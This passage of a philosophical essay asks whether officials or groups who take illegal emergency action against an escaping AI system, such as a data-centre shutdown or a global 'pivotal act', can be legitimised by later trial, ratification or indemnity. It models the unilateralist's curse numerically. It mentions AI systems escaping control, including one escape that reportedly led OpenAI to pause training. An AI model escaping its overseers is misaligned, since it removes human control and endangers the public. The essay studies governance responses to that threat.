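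Lincoln promptly and publicly asked Congress, the right body, to approve what he had done. But most members from the seceding states had left, so the Congress that approved his blockade did not represent the people he was blockading. It also voted during the war, when it could hardly have sent the new soldiers home. By 1864 Lincoln argued that necessity could make otherwise unconstitutional measures lawful. Gross acknowledges that later presidents have preferred this kind of argument to asking for forgiveness.

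In 1999 Israel's Supreme Court tried to separate forgiving an act afterwards from permitting it beforehand. A government commission had approved "moderate" physical pressure on suspected terrorists in 1987, relying on the defence of necessity. The court held that the security service had no authority to shake prisoners violently or tie them in painful positions. An interrogator who used force to find a ticking bomb might plead necessity at his own trial, but the defence could not support rules permitting force in advance. The judges admitted worrying that the ruling might make it harder to fight terrorism.

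The trials did not follow. By the late 2010s, people had filed more than a thousand complaints of abuse by interrogators, but prosecutors had not charged a single interrogator. The court later tolerated internal guidelines under which interrogators consult their superiors before using force, which looks much like the advance permission it had refused in 1999. If nobody has to prosecute, an official can be forgiven without ever explaining her actions.

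The American philosopher Henry Shue had proposed a stricter version in 1978. He wanted torture to stay illegal in all cases, so that anyone who believed it was the least evil option would have to convince a jury of peers at a public trial that it had been morally permissible. If the case really resembled the ones philosophers invent, the judge could suspend the sentence. In a 2006 article Shue retracted much of what he had conceded, partly because effective torture needs a trained organisation, which no one keeps in reserve for a single case. A group preparing a pivotal act would also need an organisation, so it would have the same trouble describing its act as a rare exception.

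A compulsory trial would have prevented what happened in Israel, but it wouldn't supply the authority that Simmons has in mind. Shue's jury decides whether the torturer had good enough reasons. The prisoner isn't on the jury, and the jurors can't consent to anything on his behalf.

### Dyzenhaus and Tushnet

David Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher at the University of Toronto, thinks that Gross gives up on the law too early. He argues that if officials learn they may act illegally whenever the danger is great enough and the public is likely to forgive them, they will come to treat breaking the law as one of their official powers. He also argues that governments feel a strong need to claim legal authority for whatever they do, so they are unlikely to make the honest confession in step 2. He would rather design lawful emergency procedures that let judges or special tribunals see secret evidence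 and check the government quickly.

Mark Tushnet, an American constitutional scholar, is more sympathetic to the model. He has argued that it is better if everyone sees emergency measures as extraordinary and outside the constitution than if courts explain them away as normal. But he emphasises that control over such measures is then political. It depends on citizens being alert and organised enough to exercise it, which frightened citizens may not be.

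Gross had replied to several objections of this kind in 2003. He expects officials in a country that respects its constitution to feel uneasy about breaking it, and to hesitate because they can't be sure of forgiveness. Knowing that they will have to give reasons later should also limit what they do. He thinks an admitted breach damages a rule less than a dishonest interpretation does, because the person who admits it acknowledges the rule. He also says that if citizens will approve anything, no constitution could save them either.

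The last reply is true but not very reassuring, because people write constitutions partly for the moments when they expect to be frightened. Gross's own evidence on uncertainty is also a problem for his argument, because when an American court orders a federal official to pay damages for violating someone's constitutional rights, the government now pays almost automatically. He mentions but does not really answer the objection that nothing in the model makes candour more binding than the other duties an official may override. An official who may break the law to save the country might think she can lie for the same reason. In an AI emergency she would also have a respectable pretext, because some of the evidence might be dangerous to publish.

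Dyzenhaus's alternative is particularly attractive here. Gross's case for going outside the law depends partly on the idea that nobody can write rules for a crisis nobody has foreseen, but people have been predicting this one for decades. A legislature could let the head of the agency close a data centre for 48 hours, require her to go to a judge within that time, and make her warn hospitals first. Such a law would remove most of the need for officials to take emergency action outside the law. In (a) no one had passed such a law, so she still has to answer for acting without it, but the legislators also have to answer for not passing it.

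### Ratifying the shutdown

Suppose the official follows Gross's model exactly. She signs the order, announces within the hour that she has no legal power to give it, and asks the legislature to meet. If the legislators assemble on the third day and vote to keep the data centres closed for another week, their vote authorises that week, and only the first three days need forgiveness. If they vote to reopen the data centres and she refuses, she is no longer seeking their approval and is ruling without it.

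How much approval she has received for those three days depends on who gave it. A prosecutor who drops the case speaks only for that office, and a president who pardons the official he appointed may be protecting himself. Juries usually give no reasons, so an acquittal wouldn't show whether the jurors admired the shutdown, pitied her or doubted some of the prosecution's evidence. An act of indemnity that the legislature passes after open debate would be much better evidence of what the public thinks. Even then, the legislators might only want to save her from ruin, as Congress apparently wanted to save Captain Little.

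The model also fits (b), although in that case the public would be forgiving her, not endorsing her order. The public could accept that she was terrified and protect her from lawsuits, but still say that she should have gone to the judge.

### Whether approval can replace consent

In English and American private law, a person can ratify what someone else did in her name. If your agent sells your car without permission, you can adopt the sale afterwards, and the law will generally treat it as though you had authorised it. But you must know the important facts and be free to refuse, and your ratification can't transfer a car that belongs to someone else.

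Some of the people affected by the shutdown could do something similar. A shopkeeper who lost ten days' trade might read the evidence, decide that the official was right, and drop his complaint. But if the shopkeeper next door lost just as much and still thinks the official panicked, it is hard to see how nine approving voters could drop his complaint for him. The three patients who died can't approve of the shutdown. Their families can forgive the wrong done to them, but it is doubtful that they can forgive on behalf of the dead.

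Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state's consent can make an otherwise wrongful act lawful only if the state gives it before or during the act. Later approval is at most a waiver, which ends that state's complaint but leaves the act wrongful. This distinction seems right for individuals too.

A defender of Gross could object that this requirement is too strict, since nobody expects ordinary laws to have unanimous support. Most people (though not Simmons) would have thought a bare majority of the legislature sufficient to give the official her power in advance, so why can't the same majority approve the shutdown a month later? The difference is that the legislators had more options beforehand. They could have refused, allowed two days instead of ten, or insisted on a warning to the hospitals. Afterwards they can decide what happens to her and what the law should be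 next time. Their approval can't restore the choice she took from them, but it still matters because they are the people who should have made the decision. It can relieve her of penalties and make the country share responsibility for what she did.

### Luck and the quality of the decision

Jefferson thought people should judge an officer by what he knew at the time. James Wilkinson, the general in New Orleans, had seized men he suspected of joining Aaron Burr's conspiracy and sent them away for trial, although the law entitled them to a trial in the territory. Wilkinson expected a British fleet from the sea and Burr's armed band from upriver. No fleet was coming, and the authorities had broken up the band before it reached the Mississippi. Jefferson knew all this when he wrote, but insisted that it shouldn't count against Wilkinson, who couldn't have known it. Thorburn similarly calls it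 absurd for a court to criticise such a decision because of facts that came out later.

Voters may not be so careful. Gross quotes the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's view that American society punishes officials mildly, if at all, when their lawbreaking turns out to have been justified, and more heavily when it doesn't. If approval works like that, it depends partly on luck. The official in (a) would get her act of indemnity. Another official with the same evidence might go to prison over the three deaths if the system she suspected turned out to be harmless. In (c), an official who acted on a rumour would become a heroine if it happened to be true.

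Variant (d) makes this worse, because the public can see the harm the shutdown did but not whether it prevented anything. Voters who already feared AI will believe the official saved them, and the rest will think she blundered, so the vote will mainly reflect what people thought about AI beforehand. Public judgment is also distorted when an official fails to act, because if she has good evidence but holds back and the system then kills everyone, nobody will be left to condemn her caution.

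One partial remedy is to split the judgement. A court or inquiry could first decide, using only the records from the night of the order, whether a careful person would have given it. The legislature would read that finding before voting on indemnity. The outcome could still influence legislators, but they would have to explain any vote that punished a reasonable decision or rewarded a reckless one.

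### Kosovo and the approval of other countries

The best-known attempt to judge, on the world's behalf, an illegal rescue followed NATO's intervention in Kosovo. In March 1999, NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its forces from attacking Kosovo's Albanian majority. The United Nations Security Council had not authorised the campaign, and Russia and China would probably have vetoed it. The bombing lasted 78 days and killed about 500 civilians. In 2000 the Independent International Commission on Kosovo, a group of experts set up on the initiative of Sweden's prime minister, concluded that NATO's action had been "illegal but legitimate". It considered the action illegal because the Security Council had not approved it, but justified because diplomacy had been exhausted and the bombing had freed most of Kosovo's people from a long period of oppression.

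In Simmons's terms, "legitimate" is the wrong word. Both of the commission's reasons suggest that bombing was a good decision, but neither explains how NATO's nineteen governments acquired the right to make it. The second reason also depends on the outcome. If Yugoslavia's government had held out, NATO would have made the same decision in March on the same evidence, but that reason would no longer support it. The commission also represented nobody, so although it could publish a widely respected opinion, it couldn't ratify NATO's decision.

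Governments were less definite. Two days after the bombing began, Russia and others asked the Security Council to demand that it stop. Three members voted in favor and twelve against, but five of those twelve belonged to NATO. In June the council set up an international administration in Kosovo without approving the campaign that had made it possible. Some lawyers regard these votes as ratifying the campaign afterward, though states can decline to condemn something without endorsing it. In 2000 the Group of 77, which represents more than 130 developing countries, rejected the supposed right of humanitarian intervention.

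Emergency action against AI would in one respect be harder to ratify internationally than NATO's intervention in Kosovo. Kosovo's Albanians were an identifiable group in obvious danger, and a great many of them wanted the intervention. After a pivotal act, the people supposedly rescued would include everyone on earth, and many would deny that they had been in danger.

Suppose a group permanently stops the development of advanced AI everywhere and then surrenders in its own country, where a jury acquits its members. The jury is twelve people from one city applying that country's criminal law. The country's parliament could then pass an act of indemnity and claim to speak for its own citizens. Neither body can speak for a Kenyan farmer or an Indian software engineer, who had no part in choosing it. The United Nations General Assembly comes closest to speaking for everybody, but it gives each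 state one vote regardless of population, and many member governments never won a free election. On Simmons's account, legitimacy also has to hold for each person separately. At most, therefore, each country could waive its own complaint, and any country that refused would still have one.

The same difficulty arises with Jefferson's comparison of the Louisiana Purchase to a guardian investing a child's money. Congress approved and paid for the purchase, but nobody asked the settlers, the enslaved people or the Native American nations who lived there. The child in the comparison can at least disavow the bargain. If a group imposed and enforced a permanent global ban on advanced AI, the countries that objected could condemn the group but could not undo the ban.

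The approval might also do little to make the action legitimate if the group kept the power it had used. Simmons rejects the idea that a government becomes legitimate because its subjects feel loyal to it. People have often come to feel obligated to rulers who just had irresistible power over them, and a government could produce that feeling by indoctrination. A group that controlled the world's only advanced AI would be unusually able to do this. To get meaningful approval, it would have to give up that control before asking, and let people reverse the action if they refused. But if any country could reverse the action for itself, the danger might return for everybody, and the action would no longer be pivotal.

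## Whether a promise to face trial makes emergency action less dangerous

A promise to stand trial can't give anyone authority over other people, but it might protect those people. If everyone who considered emergency action against AI expected to answer for it in court, perhaps only those with very good evidence would go ahead. The criminal law scholar Sanford Kadish made this argument about officials who might torture a prisoner to prevent an attack. He asked whether the risk of punishment would deter them in all but extraordinary circumstances, and replied, "The answer is of course yes, that's the point." Froomkin's *Oren Gross on Torture* (2004) reprints the passage in which Gross quotes this approvingly and says that Gross's model makes such measures "extremely costly".

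Whether this works for AI depends on how many people could act and how much they mind going to prison.

### The most optimistic person decides

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied situations in which any one of several people can do something that affects everybody, whatever the others think. They all want what is best for everybody, but each judges the act's value separately. The unilateralist's curse is that a harmful act will happen if just one of them mistakenly thinks it is good, and the more people there are, the more likely somebody is to make that mistake.

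In one of their examples, any of twenty countries could cool the planet by spraying particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, the twentieth goes ahead, and temperatures fall everywhere. In a real case from 1859, a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia, which many other people could have done but hadn't. Austin reportedly thought that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

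Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that everyone else at the auction thinks the winner paid too much.

Suppose five officials, including the head of the computing agency, could each order the shutdown. Each estimates the order's value. A negative value means the order would do more harm than good. Their errors are independent and follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of the estimates fall within one unit of the true value. Each official orders the shutdown if her estimate is above a threshold, which for now is zero.

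If the true value is −1, an official orders the shutdown only if she overestimates the value by more than one unit. The chance of this is about 16%, so she holds back 84% of the time. But all five officials hold back only 0.84⁵ of the time, or about 42%, so somebody orders a harmful shutdown about 58% of the time. In general, the chance that somebody acts is 1 − Φ(T − V)ᴺ, where V is the true value, T the threshold, N the number of officials and Φ(x) the chance that a normally distributed error is below x.

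The trouble arises because the highest of the five estimates determines whether the shutdown happens. None of these officials is selfish or biased, and if they acted on the average of their estimates, they would order the harmful shutdown only about 1% of the time.

Real people's errors are seldom independent. Five officials who have read the same alarming memo may all overestimate the danger, and then they behave more like one person than five. This weakens the unilateralist's curse, but it also means that consulting one another won't correct the mistake.

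*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the idea of a curse on the grounds that people who defied their contemporaries have often done the world good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may look that way. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked a secret history of the Vietnam War although most people with access to it presumably thought nobody should. They reply that people may remember successes better than failures, and that deference to authority may have held people back so much in the past that the curse merely restored the balance. Neither reply proves that unilateral action has usually been harmful. But Ellsberg, like Edward Snowden, informed the public and left the larger decision to it, so his leak is a poor model for a shutdown.

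### What an expected penalty does to the numbers

Now suppose each official expects to go to prison if she gives the order, and dreads it enough to act only if her estimate is above 1. If the true value is −1, she acts only when her estimate is more than two units too high, which happens about 2% of the time. The chance that any of the five acts falls from 58% to about 11%.

The penalty rarely prevents a good order. If the true value is +1, each of the five officials has an even chance of acting, so all five hold back only once in 32 times. At least one therefore acts about 97% of the time, compared with nearly 100% if nobody fears prison.

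Bostrom and colleagues calculated how cautious such people should be if they can't communicate but all follow the same rule. They assumed that the true values of possible acts also follow a bell curve, centred on zero. The best threshold is then 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. So for five officials who hadn't thought about the curse, a penalty that raised the threshold to 1 would make them roughly as cautious as they should have been anyway.

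If the officials already allow for their own fallibility, the penalty may deter too many good shutdowns. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people who make this allowance act more conservatively, so the curse doesn't affect everyone who acts alone. Suppose the five officials already use a threshold of 1, and fear of prison raises it to 2. They almost never order a harmful shutdown, but they order a good one only about 58% of the time.

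The bargain is also much worse if only one official can act. The penalty cuts her chance of ordering a harmful shutdown from 16% to 2%, but also cuts her chance of ordering a good one from 84% to 50%. In variant (a), where no lawful route remained, there may have been nobody else to act if the official had been too afraid to.

### Prison compared with extinction

All these figures depend on how much the officials mind going to prison. If one unit of value is a hundred lives saved, an official with a threshold of 1 will go to prison only if she expects to save more than a hundred people. An official with a threshold of 0.01 will go to prison to save more than one, which is admirable but not extraordinary. At that lower threshold, somebody orders a harmful shutdown about 57% of the time, so the penalty prevents almost nothing.

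Someone who thinks humanity is at stake is counting billions of lives, so her threshold should be far lower still. Even a selfish person would prefer prison if she believed the escaping system would kill her along with everyone else.

In *Torture in Principle and in Practice*, McMahan (2008) makes a similar point about an imaginary captured terrorist who has hidden a nuclear bomb in a city. He thinks that with so much at stake, people would not look to the law for guidance, so it would hardly matter what the law was. He still wants to ban torture without exceptions, because such cases practically never happen and people are tempted to torture for much less. A strict ban at least gives them more to lose. Similarly, a ban on unauthorised shutdowns might stop an official who is worried about AI but not convinced that disaster is days away.

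A trial deters overconfident people even less than a fixed penalty would, because they expect to be acquitted. An official who thinks there is a 60% chance that the danger is real may worry about whether a jury will agree with her, while one who is certain will assume that it will. The state could rule out acquittal by punishing everyone who acts, including those who turn out to be right, but then it would punish the official in (a), who doesn't deserve it.

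### What the prospect of a trial might still do

The threat of prison is most effective at deterring people who invent an emergency. Suppose an official has secretly bet against a company's shares, or wants revenge on its chief executive, and falsely claims that its AI is escaping. Because he doesn't believe anyone will die if he does nothing, he weighs only his profit or revenge against ten years in prison. A trial would also expose his motives. This benefit is real but limited, because people who sincerely but mistakenly believe there is an emergency are probably at least as dangerous as frauds.

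The prospect of a trial also gives an official reasons both to write things down, as Wolfgang Daschner did on the day he ordered a subordinate to threaten Magnus Gäfgen, and to hide things. Chesterman (2007), in *Secrets and Lies*, argues that an official who openly admits to breaking the law is admitting her guilt for any later prosecution, so she is unlikely to be candid unless somebody guarantees her forgiveness. He adds that police officers and intelligence agents, who do most of this work, don't answer to voters and may feel little pressure to explain themselves. An agency head who closes every large data centre can hardly keep the closure secret, but she can still conceal that a colleague told her the alarm was false.

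Someone who expects to face a court might ask for advice first, which could do more good than the penalty. If at least two of the five officials must think it right to close the data centres, then on the same assumptions as before, a harmful shutdown goes ahead about 18% of the time and a good one 99.7% of the time. If a majority must agree, the figures are about 3% and 97%.

| Who can order the shutdown | Harmful order goes ahead (true value −1) | Good order goes ahead (true value +1) |
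|---|---|---|
| Any one official, with no fear of prison | 58% | over 99.9% |
| Any one official, with a strong fear of prison (threshold 1) | 11% | 97% |
| Any one official, with almost no fear of prison (threshold 0.01) | 57% | over 99.9% |
| Any two officials who agree | 18% | 99.7% |
| A majority of the five | 3% | 97% |

A majority vote therefore prevents more harmful shutdowns than the strong penalty does, without preventing more good ones. It also works on people who don't care about prison, as long as the controls actually need several people to operate them. If asking for advice only helps someone's case in court later, a zealot can skip it or ask only a colleague she knows will agree.

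Legal advice can also become a way to avoid blame. In August 2002, lawyers in the US Justice Department wrote a secret memorandum on interrogation which, as Chesterman recounts, limited the definition of physical torture to pain like that of organ failure or death. An interrogator who relied on it could say he had consulted a lawyer, but nobody had given him an honest second opinion.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways of deferring to a group, with the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". A rule that only the tallest person may decide would remove the curse, though nobody would accept it. A more practical rule is to follow existing laws where they give the decision to a particular person or body. For the official, that means leaving the decision about the data centres to the legislature and the courts. But they note that national laws don't solve the problem between countries,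 because the government with the most favourable view of a plan is the most likely to allow it. The same problem arises with any pivotal act that one country's law permits and other countries oppose.

Bostrom et al. suggest that an official who can't reach her colleagues should imagine a vote and act only if she thinks most of them would agree. The result depends heavily on whom she includes. A group that has spent years preparing a pivotal act might poll only the few organisations able to carry one out, leaving out everyone who thought it a bad idea and never developed the means. Bostrom et al. note that this would skew the vote, and they also mention the case for including everyone the act would affect.

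Despite these benefits, a penalty may select the wrong people. Suppose that four of the five officials dread prison and have a threshold of 1, while the fifth doesn't mind it at all. The chance of a harmful shutdown rises from 11% to about 23%, and the fifth official is involved in roughly two thirds of the cases where somebody acts. If she is like Kaliayev in Camus's play, who went willingly to the gallows, the penalty may even attract her. The officials who hold back may be more careful than she is, or they may just have more to lose by going to prison, for example because they have small children.

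The promise could also make a mistaken person more confident. An official might have held back because the decision wasn't hers to make, but she loses that scruple if she decides that standing trial afterwards would put this right. If the scruple had kept all five officials' thresholds at 1, and losing it drops them to zero, the chance of a harmful shutdown rises from 11% to 58%. Nobody knows how often people reason this way, but the mistake is familiar, since drivers who have already decided to pay for any damage tend to be a little less careful.

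### Whether anyone would keep the promise

The official in the shutdown case has an ordinary job in an ordinary country, so the police can arrest her the morning after the order whether or not she promised to surrender. Her promise therefore adds little to what the state can already do.

If a pivotal act leaves a group in control of the only advanced AI in the world, there may be no police force able to arrest its members. They promised to face trial when the promise required no sacrifice, but keeping it would now mean giving up their liberty and probably their power. They might also have respectable reasons for delay. They could say, perhaps correctly each time, that nobody else knows how to run the system safely or that a rival is about to build another one.

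A promise may no longer fit the circumstances, even if the people who made it intend to keep it. GovAI's *Stable Agreements* deals with agreements made before advanced AI exists that are meant to shape the world after it. One of its examples is a business that rents a neon sign for years and then finds that wartime lighting restrictions have made it useless. Similarly, a group might promise to surrender to a particular national court, and later find that the government has fallen or that the judges depend on the group's AI for their security. Its members would then have to decide for themselves what the promise required, although the promise was meant to let someone else judge them.

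A penalty that reaches only small or unsuccessful acts gives people who have already decided to break the law a reason to attempt something larger. A person who closes one company's data centre for an afternoon will face trial. Someone who tries to stop AI development everywhere will face trial if she fails, but perhaps not if she succeeds.

### Judging a catastrophe that never happened

Suppose an official closes the data centres when the evidence gives a 30% chance that an AI system is about to escape, and no catastrophe follows. If the closure was certain to prevent a catastrophe, there would have been none whether or not the danger was real. A juror who learns only that there was no catastrophe should therefore still put the chance at 30%.

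The same problem arises with wars that a government starts to prevent a future attack. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed a system for reviewing such wars. They discuss the invasion of Iraq, which the United States justified mainly by saying that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. They noted that nine months later the United States had arguably shown neither that the weapons had existed nor that there had been good reason to think they did. But inspectors in Iraq at least knew what they were looking for. Investigators could study a stored copy of the official's AI system, but they might have to run it to learn much, which would be reckless if she was right. Good behaviour during a test also wouldn't prove that the system would have behaved well outside one.

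In variant (d), a court that concentrates on what happened afterwards may struggle to distinguish a careful official from a reckless one. If both officials expect the same verdict, the prospect of a trial gives neither a reason to be careful. The court can give them that reason only by examining what each official knew and how she checked it.

McMahan suggests how a court might do this when he considers someone who refused to torture a prisoner and later learned that torture could have prevented a tragedy. He would tell her that she acted as she should have, because in the great majority of situations that looked the same to her, torture would have been useless or unnecessary. A court could similarly ask how often an alarm like the official's turns out to be true, but there have been too few such alarms to calculate a reliable rate. One of them, the escape that led OpenAI to pause its training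 in August 2026, did not end in catastrophe.

### Arrangements made beforehand

An official could make her promise to face trial more useful by lodging her evidence with an independent body before she acts. She would submit the test results, her colleagues' objections, her estimate of the danger, and a statement of what would show that she was wrong. She couldn't then improve her reasons after seeing how things turned out. Writing down a probability might also make her notice how little evidence she had for it.

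But if she has time to prepare a file for an independent body, she usually has time to ask a judge for an order. Once the body has read the file, it must also choose between warning the authorities, who may stop her, and keeping quiet, which helps her. Being stopped may be the best result, even though she doesn't want it. A sealed deposit avoids this choice, but then nobody can point out her mistakes until it is too late. In an emergency that leaves her only an hour, the most she can do is send copies of the raw evidence to somebody she doesn't control.

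Buchanan and Keohane's proposal avoids some of these problems because it requires governments to ask first. A state that wanted to start a preventive war would have to

1. sign a contract with a diverse group of other states,
2. present its evidence to the United Nations Security Council,
3. agree in advance that an impartial body would review the war afterwards, and
4. accept penalties if the review found that it had given false information or used too much force.

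If the Security Council refused, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with its own rules for review. States that had opposed the war could also face penalties if the review went against them.

This last feature would be valuable for AI. If the government refuses an official's plea for a legal order, she risks prison by acting without one, while the ministers who refused usually risk nothing. If an inquiry could also penalise ministers who ignored good evidence and companies that concealed it, fewer officials would be left without a lawful option.

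The two authors also consider how powerful states might escape a bad review. A state might agree to pay compensation and then refuse, so they suggest that it hand over assets to a third party in advance, as the United States and Iran arranged when they settled the hostage crisis in 1981. A permanent member of the Security Council might veto the review's findings, so they suggest that the Council decide beforehand to treat votes on the review as procedural, because the veto doesn't apply to procedural matters.

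A group planning a pivotal act could also hand over money as security for their promise, but losing it would matter little to people who controlled the world's most powerful technology. To bind themselves, they would have to give others control of that technology before they acted, and they could then no longer act alone. An arrangement strong enough to bind them would therefore make their plan closer to a joint decision.

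Renouncing personal gain is easier. The official can sell any shares that would rise or fall with the shutdown, promise to resign, and refuse any higher office. Others can check these steps, which remove several bad motives. But she would still have the satisfaction of having saved the country. Even if a group refused every salary and title after a pivotal act, it would still have the satisfaction of having decided the world's future according to its own preferences.

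The final safeguard is a tribunal outside the official's country or government. Chesterman points out that prosecutors and presidents, who can drop a case or pardon an offender, belong to the branch of government most likely to have broken the law. Foreign judges would have less reason to protect her, and could hear complaints from people abroad who had lost money or medical care, but someone would still have to hand her over. The International Criminal Court tries people for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, and an unauthorised shutdown is normally none of these. States would have to create a suitable tribunal by treaty, and it could judge the head of a computing agency much more easily than a group that no state could arrest.

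### A strict rule and a lenient court

If a court acquits the official in (a), the next official may expect the same treatment. If the court convicts her to discourage the next official, it punishes someone who did the right thing. *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (Dan-Cohen, 1984) describes an imaginary society that could avoid this choice.

Dan-Cohen, a law professor at Berkeley, built on Jeremy Bentham's distinction between two kinds of instruction. "Let no man steal" is addressed to the public, while "hang anyone convicted of stealing" is addressed to judges. Dan-Cohen calls the first a conduct rule and the second a decision rule. Bentham thought the second implied the first, but Dan-Cohen denies that the two must match. He asks the reader to imagine that the public and the officials live in separate soundproof rooms, where each group hears only the rules addressed to it. He calls this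 "acoustic separation".

He applies this to duress, the plea that someone committed a crime because of a threat. One view is that the law should be firmest when temptation is greatest. Another is that it is unfair to punish a person for yielding to pressure that the judge might also have yielded to. If the public and the judges were in separate soundproof rooms, the law could satisfy both views. The public would be told that threats are no excuse, so people would resist as long as they could, and judges would be told to acquit those who could not resist.

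The same arrangement would suit the shutdown. Officials with access to the controls would hear that nobody may ever close a data centre without legal authority, while only judges would hear that they should acquit anyone who did so in circumstances like (a). No official could count on an acquittal, because she wouldn't know it was possible.

In real societies, the public can hear about the decision rule and may treat it as permission. But Dan-Cohen thinks some separation exists wherever officials hear certain messages more clearly than the public does. For example, judges don't usually tell jurors that they can acquit a defendant in defiance of the law. He stresses that identifying such practices doesn't mean endorsing them.

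Emergency action against AI would be about the worst place to rely on this kind of separation. The few people in a position to act are well educated, most could afford a lawyer, and all of them would read about the first official's trial. Even if the judges gave no reasons, others could guess the rule from the results, as Dan-Cohen recognises. Keeping the leniency hidden would also conflict with the promise to stand trial, because the trial is supposed to produce a full public account of what happened and how the court judged it.

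In 2014 Anthony Romero, then head of the American Civil Liberties Union, proposed that President Obama pardon the people who had authorised torture under President Bush. He disliked the idea but thought pardons would at least establish that these people had committed crimes. The law professor Eric Posner replied that future torturers would expect pardons too, according to The Dish's *Should Obama Pardon Bush?* (2014). A reader of Froomkin's post had made much the same point ten years earlier and, to preserve the deterrent, was willing to consider punishing even someone whose act was morally right.

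Posner's point matters less for people who are sure that everyone is about to die, since punishment hardly deterred them anyway. It matters more for frauds, who could falsely claim to be responding to an emergency, and for people who are frightened but undecided. It also matters for conscientious officials who obey the law because they think the decision is somebody else's. If the first official were acquitted and praised for trusting her own judgement, they would have reason to think the decision might be theirs.

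Posner and Adrian Vermeule draw a different lesson in *Should Coercive Interrogation Be Legal?* They argue against what they call the "outlaw and forgive" approach, which forbids an act in all cases and then relies on pardons or acquittals when it was justified. They say that if coercive interrogation is ever justified and its benefits outweigh the risks, the law should permit it under strict regulation. McMahan rejects this for torture because officials would be judging their own case, and even those with good aims will be tempted to invent a justification.

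McMahan's objection has less force against the kind of law that Dyzenhaus's approach would favour, such as a power to close a data centre for 48 hours. The head of the agency could still misuse the power, but a judge would soon review her decision, and the data centre could reopen. A legislature could announce such a rule openly, so the courts would not need to keep their leniency quiet. It could not announce a similar rule for a pivotal act, which a judge might be unable to reverse.
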